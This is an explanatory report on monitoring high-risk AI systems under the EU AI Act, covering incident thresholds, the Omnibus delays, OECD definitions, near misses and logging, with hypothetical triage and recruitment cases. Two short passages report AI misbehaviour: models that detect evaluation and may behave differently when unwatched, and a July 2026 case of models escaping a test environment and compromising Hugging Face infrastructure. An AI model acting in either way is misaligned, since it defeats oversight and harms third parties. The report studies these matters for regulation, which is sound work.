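# Monitoring high-risk AI systems in use for harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights

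## What is monitored, by whom, and why testing before release is not enough

Post-market monitoring is the systematic collection and analysis of data on how a product performs once people use it. Makers of medicines and medical devices have long had to do it. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets common rules for artificial intelligence across the Union, extends the duty to high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it serves one of the sensitive uses the Act lists. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law, gives robot-assisted surgery, software that sorts job applicants' CVs and credit scoring as examples. Monitoring is meant to catch harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights that testing before release did not show.

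*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) describes a hypothetical company that supplies triage software to a hospital's emergency department. The software labels arriving patients as high or low priority, and staff use the label when deciding who gets scarce emergency treatment. In the Act's terms, the company is the provider because it developed the system and supplies it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the system in its work. The patient is an affected person, someone whose situation the output changes, although patients never use the software and may not know it exists.

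The provider tests the system at length, the results are good, and the system gets its certificate. Then a respiratory disease breaks out that affects older patients most, and the patients arriving at the hospital no longer resemble those in the data used to build the model. This is usually called drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in how those data relate to the truth. The provider responds by retraining the model on new hospital data every night for about a month. It also adds constraints meant to even out treatment between age groups, and explanations such as "had this patient been ten years older, with a lower severity score, the priority would have been high". Meanwhile, the hospital's own data engineers make further changes through a programming interface, where the provider can't see them. Accuracy stays the same, but clinicians reviewing charts eventually notice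 that the explanations and outcomes of different patients match so neatly that they are no use in a conversation with a family. The provider insists that it is still the same system, but many clinicians want a full re-assessment and some have stopped trusting it.

Ferrario asks when an updated system legally becomes a new one, but other details of the story matter more for monitoring. The provider's headline number showed no problem, and the people who noticed something were reading charts. Changes that the provider could not see may be part of the cause. The provider has also sold licences to twelve institutions in the same country, so other emergency departments may have the same problem without anyone having looked for it.

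### What a test cannot contain

Testing before release is valuable but not enough, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), report AI 800-4 of the US standards institute NIST. Testers mostly work in controlled settings, where they choose the inputs and keep the surroundings constant. They control neither once the system is in use. The report cites systems that performed differently in use than their tests had suggested, even after rigorous and extensive testing.

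A further difficulty, mainly with generative AI, is that outputs can vary for the same input. A triage classifier like Ferrario's will normally give the same label to the same patient data until someone retrains it. A chatbot may answer the same question differently the second time, so a good answer in a test is weak evidence that the next one will be good. Some models can also detect when they are being evaluated, and Rao and colleagues note that this raises the suspicion that they behave differently when they are not.

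An outbreak can create a new population, as in Ferrario's story, but so can using the system in a new place. A system that a provider tested on patients in one city will be used on a new population as soon as a rural hospital starts using it.

Working habits are harder to test because they form after release. A nurse who has seen the software label patients correctly for six months may look less closely at those it marks as low priority. She may then miss errors she would once have caught, so harm to patients can rise even though the software's error rate hasn't changed. These habits can also affect the data used for retraining. If patients marked as low priority wait longer, the hospital's records reflect the wait as well as the illness, and a model retrained on those records learns partly from the consequences of its own earlier labels. Rao and colleagues list feedback loops between people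 and AI among the things that monitors find difficult to capture.

Testing before release can miss rare harms because it covers too few patients. If a harm affects each patient independently with probability *p*, a test on *n* patients will show no cases with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. So a test on 3,000 patients in which nobody is harmed is still consistent, at the customary 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate as high as one in a thousand. At that rate, the system would harm 600 people a year across twelve hospitals that each see 50,000 emergency patients a year (an invented but plausible figure). To lower the upper limit on the rate to one in ten thousand, testers would need about 30,000 patients without a single case. Few tests are that large. A system in use reaches that many patients within months, but the harms will be detected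 only if someone counts them.

### Six kinds of monitoring

People who run AI systems do not agree on what they should count, or even on the terms to use. To address this, Rao and colleagues at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation drafted a set of categories from 23 papers that either described real cases of monitoring or advanced the methods for it. In April and May 2025 they held three workshops, which drew about 200 outside experts from universities and industry and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They then followed up citations and participants' suggestions, which brought the total to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the staff sorted excerpts from the papers into the same categories. The results give a good picture of what practitioners worry about, but they do not measure how often problems occur. The work mainly concerns generative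 AI, though Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other kinds.

They arrive at six categories, which the triage software can illustrate:

- Functionality monitoring checks whether the system continues to work as intended, for instance whether the sickest patients still get the high label.
- Operational monitoring checks that the service stays consistent across its infrastructure, so that labels arrive on a busy night as they do on a quiet one.
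- Human factors monitoring looks at how people and the system interact, and at whether outputs are of good quality and transparent. The useless explanations in Ferrario's hospital belong here.
- Security monitoring looks for openings to attack and misuse.
- Compliance monitoring checks the system against laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring measures properties with wide downstream effects, and asks whether the system promotes "human flourishing".

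Harm to people has no category of its own among the six monitoring categories. Injury to a particular patient relates most closely to functionality and human factors, while small harms to many people fall mostly under large-scale impacts. Fundamental rights fall largely under compliance, because the law forbids employers and welfare offices to discriminate. Security and operations are relevant whenever a failure affects people, as an outage in emergency triage would. Anyone looking for harm therefore has to draw on all six categories, because a team responsible for only one, such as the engineers who watch the servers, will see only part of it.

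The human factors category made up a larger share of practitioners' workshop remarks than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that research has neglected the subject. Compliance made up a small share of both, which is worrying because software can infringe people's rights even when it works exactly as intended.

Workshop participants also had trouble working out what should happen after detection. One found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

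### From a harm to an authority

The AI Act does contain such a plan for high-risk systems, but its parts are spread over several chapters. In order, they form seven steps.

| Step | What happens | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm defined | The law fixes which harms make an event a serious incident | Article 3(49) |
| Evidence gathered | The provider collects data on the system in use; the deployer watches it and keeps its logs | Articles 72 and 26 |
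| Signal detected | Someone notices information suggesting that the system may be causing harm | Articles 72 and 26 |
| Signal investigated | The provider finds out whether the risk or harm is real and what caused it | Articles 20 and 73 |
| Finding escalated | The result reaches a person with authority to act on it | Article 17 |
| System corrected | The provider fixes, restricts, suspends, withdraws or recalls the system | Article 20 |
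| Authority told | The provider reports to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act | Article 73 |

A signal is information that nobody has yet checked. It becomes a safety finding once someone has investigated it and judged that it shows a real risk or harm. Ferrario's clinicians have a signal. Hospital management and journalists have heard about it, but nobody has established whether any patient was harmed.

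In practice the steps may overlap, and a provider may have to report to the authority before finishing its investigation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives several reasons for involving authorities, including early warning and the accountability of providers. Early warning works because an authority that receives reports from many providers can spot a harmful pattern that each provider sees only in part.

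### What Article 72 requires

Most of the evidence in this chain is supposed to come through Article 72. The European Commission's *Article 72*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to set up and document a monitoring system in proportion to the nature of the technology and the risks of the AI system. The monitoring system must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse relevant performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime, so waiting for complaints is not enough. Where relevant, the analysis must also cover interaction with other AI systems.

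Under the law, the data "may" come from deployers or from other sources. This wording leaves a gap, because the provider has the duty to monitor but a deployer, such as a hospital, holds the records. The obligation also does not cover sensitive operational data of deployers that are law-enforcement authorities, so the provider can lack the most informative evidence about some of the systems with the gravest consequences for people's rights.

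The article requires the provider to gather enough information to judge whether the system still complies with Chapter III, Section 2, which contains the Act's technical requirements, such as risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It never uses the word "harm" but covers it indirectly through risk management, because Article 9 obliges the provider to use monitoring data to evaluate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider could therefore monitor only accuracy, find it stable and believe it had met its duty. In Ferrario's hospital, that provider would have missed everything the clinicians saw.

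The provider must base this monitoring on a written post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation it keeps for the authorities. The Act originally required the European Commission to set a binding template for the plan. In its answers to common questions, the Commission said it proposed dropping this requirement to give businesses "more flexibility". The amended article instead requires guidance, "including a template", by 2 September 2027. This gives providers some freedom, but authorities probably lose something because plans without a common format are harder to compare. Comparing plans is how an authority would notice that one provider of triage software measures far less than its competitors.

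Providers that already run a monitoring system under certain product laws, such as those for medical devices, can add the elements required by Article 72 to it if the protection is equivalent. Financial institutions can do the same for some of their AI systems, including those for credit scoring. The paragraph that allows this refers to integrating the elements "using the template", so the template may be more binding on providers that combine their plans than on those that write a separate one.

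### Whether the duties apply yet

As of December 2026, it is hard to say whether anyone has to do any of this. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to start. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the AI Act, which contain the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Those sections now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The legislators cited late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

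Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. Under the amended wording in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, provisions that the article does not single out apply from 2 August 2026. On a literal reading, the duties to monitor and to report serious incidents have therefore applied for four months. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* also gives the August 2026 date at the top. The law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) similarly describes the deferral as "limited to Chapter III", though the undeferred duties it refers to are mainly those on transparency.

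Even if Articles 72 and 73 formally apply now, as the literal reading has it, there is almost nothing for them to apply to. Both articles bind providers of high-risk AI systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part of the Act. Article 72 also requires providers to check their systems against requirements that do not yet apply. The amended Article 111(2) applies the Act to high-risk systems that were on the market before Chapter III's date of application only if their design changes significantly from that date on. On the natural reading, this limit covers every high-risk system sold today.

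The European Commission appears to read the law the same way. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat Article 6 and "the corresponding obligations" as postponed together. Its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* limits the enforcement that began in August 2026 to general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, "the obligations regarding high-risk systems" start on the two later dates. None of these passages names Article 72 or 73. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) did date the reporting duty to August 2026, but when it was published in September 2025, the rest of the high-risk regime for listed uses had the same date, so it doesn't show whether the reporting duty was later postponed with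 the rest. When the legislators reached their deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons counted monitoring and incident reporting among the rules facing delay.

The Commission's apparent reading is the better one because it explains why the guidance on monitoring plans is due exactly three months before the high-risk rules begin for listed uses. That deadline would be strangely late if the duty already applied. But the classification guidelines are a draft and do not bind anyone, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. A short amendment to Article 113 would have removed the doubt.

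Article 111(2) matters beyond this dispute because it covers systems already in use. If Ferrario's provider sells its triage software before December 2027 and never significantly changes the design, the Act's monitoring duties may never apply to that software. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. For other systems, much will depend on what counts as a significant change. The provider and clinicians would disagree, for example, over whether a month of overnight retraining with new fairness constraints qualifies.

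Sometimes there is also no authority to report to. Member States were supposed to designate authorities by August 2025, but in July 2026 Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) reported that most were behind schedule and that the process would probably continue for "the coming months and years".

### Products outside the duties

Articles 72 and 73 will not cover some products even after 2028. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists EU product-safety laws for cars, aircraft, trains, marine equipment and farm vehicles, among others. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in these products, and Articles 72 and 73 are not among them. The lawmakers left these products to their own sectoral legislation, so vehicle law applies when a driver-assistance system fails on the road.

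The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A, where the full high-risk rules apply, to Section B. Unlike for the other products there, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect Articles 72 and 73 along with the technical requirements, and are due to apply by 2 August 2028. Makers of AI-controlled machines can therefore expect similar duties under the Machinery Regulation, but the Commission has yet to settle the wording.

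Medical devices remain in Section A. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*, reports that the Act's requirements will add to existing device law rather than replace it. The Omnibus lets the Commission reduce the overlap where a Section A law already protects people equally well. The articles it can reduce include Article 17 on quality management and Article 20 on corrective action, but not Articles 72 and 73.

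## Which harms count

The AI Act sets two thresholds for providers' duties. A provider must act when its system presents a "risk" to people's health, safety or fundamental rights under Article 79(1), even if the system has not yet harmed anyone. Under Article 3(49), an event becomes a "serious incident" once it has led to one of four kinds of harm, and the provider must report it under Article 73. A risk can last for years because it lies in the system, whereas a serious incident is a specific event affecting particular people. For example, triage software that regularly underrates heart attacks in women presents a risk even in a month when nurses catch every error.

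### When a system presents a risk

The test in Article 79(1) of the AI Act comes from Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on market surveillance. Under that law, a product presents a risk if it could harm health, safety or certain other public interests to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, given its purpose and foreseeable use. The AI Act applies this test to AI systems and adds fundamental rights. The test therefore allows some harm. For example, all triage software mislabels some patients, but it presents a risk in this sense only if it does so more often, or with worse results, than its purpose can justify.

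A provider that learns of such a risk must immediately investigate the causes and inform the market surveillance authority (Article 20). A deployer with reason to suspect such a risk must tell the provider and the authority, and stop using the system (Article 26). Authorities should therefore hear about some dangers before anyone is hurt, though these reports don't have fixed deadlines like those in Article 73.

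Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that each part of that definition can be read in several ways. The paper is mainly about how the Act sorts systems into risk levels, but a provider that monitors a system in use faces the same ambiguities.

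The probability of harm depends on whether it is measured for one person or for everyone the system affects. Suppose triage software seriously harms one patient in every 100,000. The probability of serious harm is 0.001 per cent for a single patient. Across twelve hospitals that together see 600,000 patients a year, the probability that it seriously harms at least one patient in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^600,000, or more than 99 per cent, and the expected number of patients harmed is six. Gasiola and colleagues make the same point about social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects accumulate.

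A provider can also benefit from missing data. If it estimates the probability of harm from the share of recorded cases that ended badly, and it has recorded no such cases, its estimate is zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies pick the interpretation that suits them, and a company that picks this one has a reason to collect less data. An upper limit such as the 3/*n* for harm-free tests gives the provider a reason to collect more, because it can lower the limit only by checking more patients.

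Severity is even harder to measure when the harm is to rights. A breach of privacy often leaves no visible damage, though courts sometimes award compensation for one. Gasiola and colleagues cite a case in which an EU court awarded €400 to a person whose data the European Commission had unlawfully transferred abroad. But nobody has a convincing way to price freedom of expression, and Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by severity instead.

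They also argue that the Act implies looking at severity first and probability second. A provider that did this would investigate a single credible report of a death at once. The alternative is to use expected risk, Σ *P*(*E*) × *s*(*E*), which multiplies the probability of each harmful event *E* by its severity and adds up the results. A harm of severity 1,000 with a probability of one in 100,000 then contributes 0.01, while a nuisance of severity 1 that affects one person in fifty contributes 0.02, so a provider that ranked its signals this way would look into the nuisance first.

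### The four kinds of serious incident

Under Article 3(49), a malfunction of an AI system, or an incident involving one, is a serious incident if it results, directly or indirectly, in any of these harms:

- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- (b) serious and irreversible disruption to the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) a breach of duties under EU law whose purpose is to protect fundamental rights;
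- (d) serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act does not explain "serious" or "incident". The European Commission tried to do so in its draft incident guidance of September 2025, and took comments until 7 November that year. Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, announced further work on the subject for 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the text as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that already takes account of the July 2026 Omnibus. The bank also gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for the reporting duty, which supports the view that the duty starts with the other high-risk rules. The draft is the best guide available for now, but it is not binding and several of its lists are visibly unfinished.

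The draft defines a malfunction as a system's failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in its technical documentation. Examples include misclassifications and temporary downtime. The Commission describes an incident more loosely, as an unplanned deviation in performance. That description fits a broken system better than a biased one. If lending software uses postcodes exactly as its designers intended, and so rejects applicants from minority neighbourhoods, its performance has not deviated from what was planned. Yet the Commission gives this case as an example of a serious incident. The example is a better guide than the description, which would exclude discrimination built into a system's design.

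The Commission adapted its list of serious harms to health from guidance on medical devices. The list includes life-threatening illness or injury, temporary or permanent impairment of a bodily function, a new or extended hospital stay, and treatment needed to prevent a life-threatening condition or an impairment. It also covers chronic disease and harm to an unborn child. Even a broken wrist would probably qualify, because it temporarily impairs a bodily function.

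Serious psychological disease also counts if it keeps a person from significant life activities, including day-to-day functioning. A depression that keeps someone off work for two months would meet this test, but an evening of distress after a humiliating exchange with a chatbot would not. Cases in between are difficult because "disease" suggests a diagnosis, which takes time and which many people never seek. A provider may learn only that a user has stopped eating and sleeping. Because the Commission's criterion is about functioning, the provider would do better to judge by how the person is coping than to wait for a diagnosis.

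**Critical infrastructure** means whatever is necessary to provide an essential service, such as electricity or water. Disruption to it counts under limb (b) only if it is both serious and irreversible. The Commission's examples of seriousness include an imminent threat to life but also "disruption in social and economic activities", which almost any long outage would cause, so irreversibility is the condition that excludes most events. Disruption is irreversible, for example, when operators have to rebuild physical infrastructure, patient records cannot be recovered, or a substation will take years to replace. If a city loses power for three days and then fully recovers it, the event falls outside limb (b), but it would still be a serious incident under limb (a) if somebody died because a ventilator stopped.

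The provider must report such a disruption within two days of becoming aware of it. Two days may be too short to find out whether technicians can restore lost records, so the Commission asks for an initial report when it is still unclear whether the disruption is irreversible.

**Property.** Damage is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose. Under the draft, it should also exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price, but passing that minimum does not by itself make damage serious. If the AI safety control of a €3,000 gas boiler fails, damage of less than €150 would not count. A €200 repair passes the minimum, but the damage is probably not serious if the boiler soon works again. Purchase price is an odd measure for inherited furniture, or for a house bought forty years ago at a tenth of its present value. The Commission also lists other considerations, including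 cultural significance, permanence and the effect on people's livelihoods.

All of this concerns physical damage. A missed loan or benefit does not fit this well, so people whose losses are purely financial will mostly have to rely on limb (c).

For harm to the environment, the Commission borrows from EU directives on environmental liability and environmental crime. The relevant factors are the area's condition beforehand, the extent of the damage, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. A chemical spill that kills the fish in a protected river for years would count, while a brief spill in an already polluted canal might not.

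### How many people a rights violation must affect

Limb (c) is the only one of the four without the word "serious". The European Commission acknowledges this in the draft but reads the limb narrowly, reasoning that Article 73 concerns only serious incidents. It would count only infringements that significantly interfere, "on a large scale", with rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Its examples are a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender, a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods or with names from a certain region, and a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of different ethnic backgrounds.

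Elsewhere in the same draft, the Commission describes a credit-scoring system that wrongly marks one person as unreliable, so that the person does not get a loan. The example shows how software can cause harm indirectly, through somebody else's decision. But the passage is about how a system causes the serious harms of Article 3(49), so it implies that one refused loan can be such a harm. Perhaps the Commission meant only to illustrate causation. A compliance officer could not tell from the draft whether to report a single wrongly refused loan.

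She would also have to work out which legal duty the refusal breached. Banks may lawfully refuse loans, and a mistaken score does not by itself violate anyone's fundamental rights. A score based on false personal data may breach the duty of accuracy in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and one based on the applicant's ethnicity breaches equal-treatment law. A score that is wrong only because the model predicts badly may breach neither. The draft offers little help with this question, although she would have to answer it before considering scale.

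The Commission argues that without the filter, authorities would receive information that requires no action from them. For example, a hypothetical lender that scored a million applicants a year and infringed a right in 1 per cent of cases would have to file 10,000 reports, or about forty every working day. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures after each one. It must also pass reports about fundamental rights to the national bodies that protect them, and the Commission must hear of every serious incident. Many Member States were late even in designating an authority. Officials who received forty new reports a day would probably overlook an important one. A person whose case falls below the threshold can still complain to the authority under Article 85, or go to a data protection authority, an equality body or a court.

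Businesses also benefit from a clear rule. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports "broad industry criticism" of undefined and vague terms in the Act's definition, because they confuse companies trying to build reporting systems. The draft addresses only part of that complaint. It sets no number for "on a large scale", so a company would still have to guess whether thirty rejected applicants are enough.

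The legal argument against the filter begins with the wording. "Serious incident" is a defined term, so its definition settles which incidents are serious, and using the term's name to add a condition that the definition leaves out is circular. The legislators wrote "serious" into three of the definition's four parts and may have omitted it from the other because they considered any infringement of these duties serious enough.

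Even if the limb requires seriousness, that does not mean it requires many people to be affected. One death is a serious incident, and so is one person's hospital stay. Suppose the police arrest a man and hold him overnight because a facial-recognition system matched him to someone else's photograph. Few people would call his loss of liberty a minor interference, but under the draft's test his case is reportable only if the same thing happens to many others.

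The Act has a separate concept for large scale. A "widespread infringement", under Article 3(61), is a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of people in several countries. One form affects residents of at least two Member States other than the one where the breach took place or the responsible company is based. In the other, the same operator commits similar infringements in at least three Member States at once, such as a bank using the same biased score in Spain, Italy and Portugal. The Commission reads the Act as requiring that the breach also be a serious incident, and the provider then has two days to report it instead of the usual fifteen. Because the legislators defined scale and attached a shorter deadline to it here, it is less likely that they also meant limb (c) to require it without saying so.

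In practice, the filter could hide the patterns it is supposed to let through. Suppose twelve employers use the same recruitment software, and each receives one complaint from a rejected applicant. No employer would see a large-scale pattern. The provider might, but only if it collects and compares the complaints, and the draft gives it a reason not to, because nobody knows that a pattern is large-scale until someone counts the cases. Harms to small minorities may never reach the threshold. If a video-interview system misjudges every applicant with a rare speech disorder, the number of victims will stay low however badly the system treats them.

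Unreported cases are also harder for rights bodies to find, because these bodies have to know there is something to ask for. Under the amended Article 77, in the Omnibus text published by the Future of Life Institute, equality bodies and similar institutions can obtain documents through the market surveillance authority, which can request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. The threshold matters most for medical devices and some other regulated sectors, where the AI Act requires providers to report only those serious incidents that infringe rights.

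The Commission is right that authorities cannot use a report about every trivial breach, and requiring significant interference would keep most of those out. The requirement of large scale is much harder to defend, because a single proven case is often the first evidence of widespread harm. A prejudiced loan officer may treat one applicant unfairly and the next one well, but software that marks down one applicant because of her postcode will normally do the same to everybody who lives there. If the final guidance keeps the scale requirement, providers should at least apply it only when deciding whether to report, and investigate single cases regardless.

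### The OECD's wider terms

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies, already has a filter without the condition of scale. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which the OECD published after a review of more than thirty standards, laws and other frameworks, defines a serious AI incident much as the Act does. Its clause on rights, however, covers "a serious violation of human rights" or a serious breach of the laws that protect them. The case of the man whom the police wrongly held overnight would probably meet that test, but a slightly delayed answer to a request for personal data would not. The Commission aims to follow the OECD "wherever possible", so it could adopt this wording without abandoning its filter.

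The OECD also defines less serious events and events that have not yet caused harm. An AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be any injury to health, any disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event of the same kind that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Incidents and hazards can each be classed as serious. A serious incident is an AI disaster if it disrupts a whole community and may exceed the community's capacity to cope.

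Several differences from the AI Act affect what a monitoring team would record:

- The OECD includes harm from the use of a system as well as from its malfunction. The postcode case therefore fits without any argument about deviation.
- Psychological harm counts as harm to health, and in an ordinary incident it need not amount to a disease.
- Financial losses count as harm to property, so a wrongly refused loan could be an incident even if nobody's rights were infringed.
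- A "series of events" can be a single incident. Perset and Aranda chose the phrase partly because small incidents can add up to a serious one.

The last point matters most for finding harm. A provider that opens a separate file for each rejected applicant, and closes it because one rejection is not serious, may never notice that it has closed two hundred such files. Under the OECD's definition, the two hundred rejections can be recorded as one event in a single file. The definitions create no duty to report, and each country can decide which of these events should be reported to it. A provider can use the definitions to organise its internal records and then pick out the events that the AI Act requires it to report.

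### What goes missing with the near misses

Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. Article 73 of the AI Act has no corresponding category, because a serious incident must have led to harm. Suppose triage software gives a low priority to a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If nobody notices the error and the patient ends up in intensive care, the provider has to report a serious incident, but nobody has to report one if a nurse notices the error in time.

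Leaving out near misses delays an authority in recognising a pattern of harm. Suppose the software dangerously mislabels 40 patients a year, and staff catch 38 of the errors in time but the other two patients are harmed. If the authority needs four reports to recognise a pattern, it will wait about two years when it receives only reports of harm, but about five weeks when it also receives reports of near misses.

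Near misses also help to show why harm is increasing. Suppose the software again mislabels forty patients the next year, but staff catch only thirty of the errors and ten patients come to harm. Judged by harm alone, the software would seem five times as dangerous. Counting the near misses shows that the software is no worse and that staff are catching fewer of its errors. The remedy is then to change how people work with the software, because retraining the model would achieve little.

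There are good reasons not to make every near miss reportable: near misses far outnumber harms, and disputes about what could plausibly have happened are hard to settle. These reasons are weaker against a duty limited to what the OECD calls serious hazards, events that could plausibly have led to death or comparable harm. Other EU laws already cover some incidents that could cause harm. The European Commission notes in its draft that the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers incidents "capable of causing" severe disruption to services, and that a directive on critical entities covers those with the potential to disrupt essential services significantly.

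A provider should record near misses even though it need not report them as serious incidents. A dangerous error that a nurse corrected is part of the performance data that Article 72 requires the provider to collect. Repeated near misses can also show that a system presents a risk under Article 79(1), in which case the provider must investigate and inform the authority. Without a record, it cannot tell when these duties apply. The OECD's *Name it to tame it*, an introduction to the definitions, lists the potential to recur among the dimensions of harm, and near misses are the best evidence of that potential. Without records, a company will also find it hard to show that it took errors seriously. Some companies may worry that the records will later prove what they knew, but if their staff saw the errors, they knew anyway.

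Reporting rules can also miss major events. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this event was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be. Article 55 sets a separate reporting duty for powerful general-purpose models, so improving the thresholds for high-risk systems would not resolve this concern.

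### Six events against both thresholds

The table shows how the two thresholds apply to six invented events. In each one, the system is high-risk, the Act's duties apply and an investigation has confirmed the system's part in the event.

| Event | Does the system present a risk (Article 79(1))? | Is it a serious incident (Article 3(49))? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage software gives a patient with sepsis a low priority. A nurse corrects it and the patient recovers. | Possibly. It depends on how often such errors occur and how reliably staff catch them. | No. Nobody came to harm. |
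| Recruitment software rejects one qualified woman because of a gap in her CV from maternity leave. | Probably. The same rule would affect other women with such gaps. | Yes on the Act's wording, if the rejection breached equal-treatment law. No on the draft's test, unless others turn up. |
| The same software rejects hundreds of women for this reason at several employers. | Yes. | Yes, on both readings. The deadline is two days if it is also a widespread infringement. |
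| A school's AI tutor, which assesses pupils and steers their learning, repeatedly reinforces a pupil's hopeless thoughts. The pupil spends two weeks in hospital with severe depression. | Yes, unless something exceptional explains the replies. | Yes, as serious harm to health. One person is enough. |
| Software that controls a power grid cuts off a city for eight hours. Supply returns in full and nobody is hurt. | Probably. A similar failure could endanger people who depend on medical equipment at home. | No. The disruption was reversible. |
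| Police hold a man overnight because of a false facial-recognition match. | Probably, if the system is prone to such errors or officers rely on it too readily. | Yes on the Act's wording, if the arrest breached EU law protecting his rights. No on the draft's test. |

All six events give the provider reason to investigate, but only two are clearly serious incidents. For the rejected woman and the arrested man, the answer depends on whether the Commission keeps its condition of scale. The law on critical infrastructure may require a report on the power cut even though Article 73 does not.

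The pupil's case depends heavily on the system being high-risk. The tutor qualifies because the Act lists AI that assesses learning outcomes. If the pupil had the same conversation at home with a general-purpose chatbot, the harm would be the same, but Article 73 would not normally apply because ordinary conversation is not a listed use.

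## Where evidence of harm comes from, and how much goes unreported

In each of those six events, somebody already knew what had happened and what part the system had played. Monitoring usually starts with much less information. The provider of triage software can see which label its model gave a patient, but seldom learns what happened to her. The hospital knows that she died in intensive care, but sees too few such deaths to recognise a pattern across twelve hospitals. Her family may never have heard of the software. Whether anyone connects these facts depends on a few channels that different people control.

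### What logs contain and how long they last

Under Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and help the provider and deployer monitor it. The Act leaves most other details to the provider. It sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, which could help an investigator trace how a wrongful arrest happened.

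A good log for triage software would include the patient data the model received, the model's version, the priority it assigned, and whether a nurse changed that priority, since a change may point to a near miss. Even the best log doesn't cover what happens to the patient afterwards. It can show that a patient got a low priority at 21:40, but her sepsis diagnosis will be in the hospital's records, if anyone recorded it.

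A log may also leave out the step at which the error occurred. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes software built on another company's general-purpose model. The software extracts the contents of a CV, converts them into numbers, scores the applicant against the job and draws up a shortlist for a recruiter. Extraction is difficult because CVs come in so many layouts. If the software loses an applicant's degree during extraction and the log holds only the scores, she will look like a weak candidate and the log won't show the error. Punzi and colleagues also worry that the supplier of the general-purpose model may not give the recruitment software's provider enough technical information. The employer and the applicant will then lack it too.

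Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Six months is long enough to investigate a heart attack that triage missed, but too short when a doctor finds a tumour two years after a scan-reading system overlooked it, or when an applicant reads about biased recruitment software a year after her rejection. A provider could hardly argue that six months suits cancer screening, but storage costs and the duty not to keep personal data longer than necessary are both reasons to keep logs only for the minimum.

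Under the European Commission's draft incident guidance, after a serious incident a provider must inform the authority before its investigation changes log files or disables monitoring tools in a way that could affect later findings. This does not protect logs that were routinely deleted before anyone noticed the harm.

If the software runs on a hospital's own servers, the provider sees the logs only if the hospital shares them. Rao and colleagues report that sharing is difficult because activity logs may contain personal data that is illegal to share without consent, and because companies have made privacy commitments to their business customers. Some staff also put work questions to AI services through their personal accounts, which leaves no log that their employer can read.

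### What deployers and their staff pass on

A deployer must monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions and pass on relevant information for post-market monitoring. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, Article 26(5) requires it to inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the Commission's draft, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer is considered unable to reach it and takes over the provider's reporting duties.

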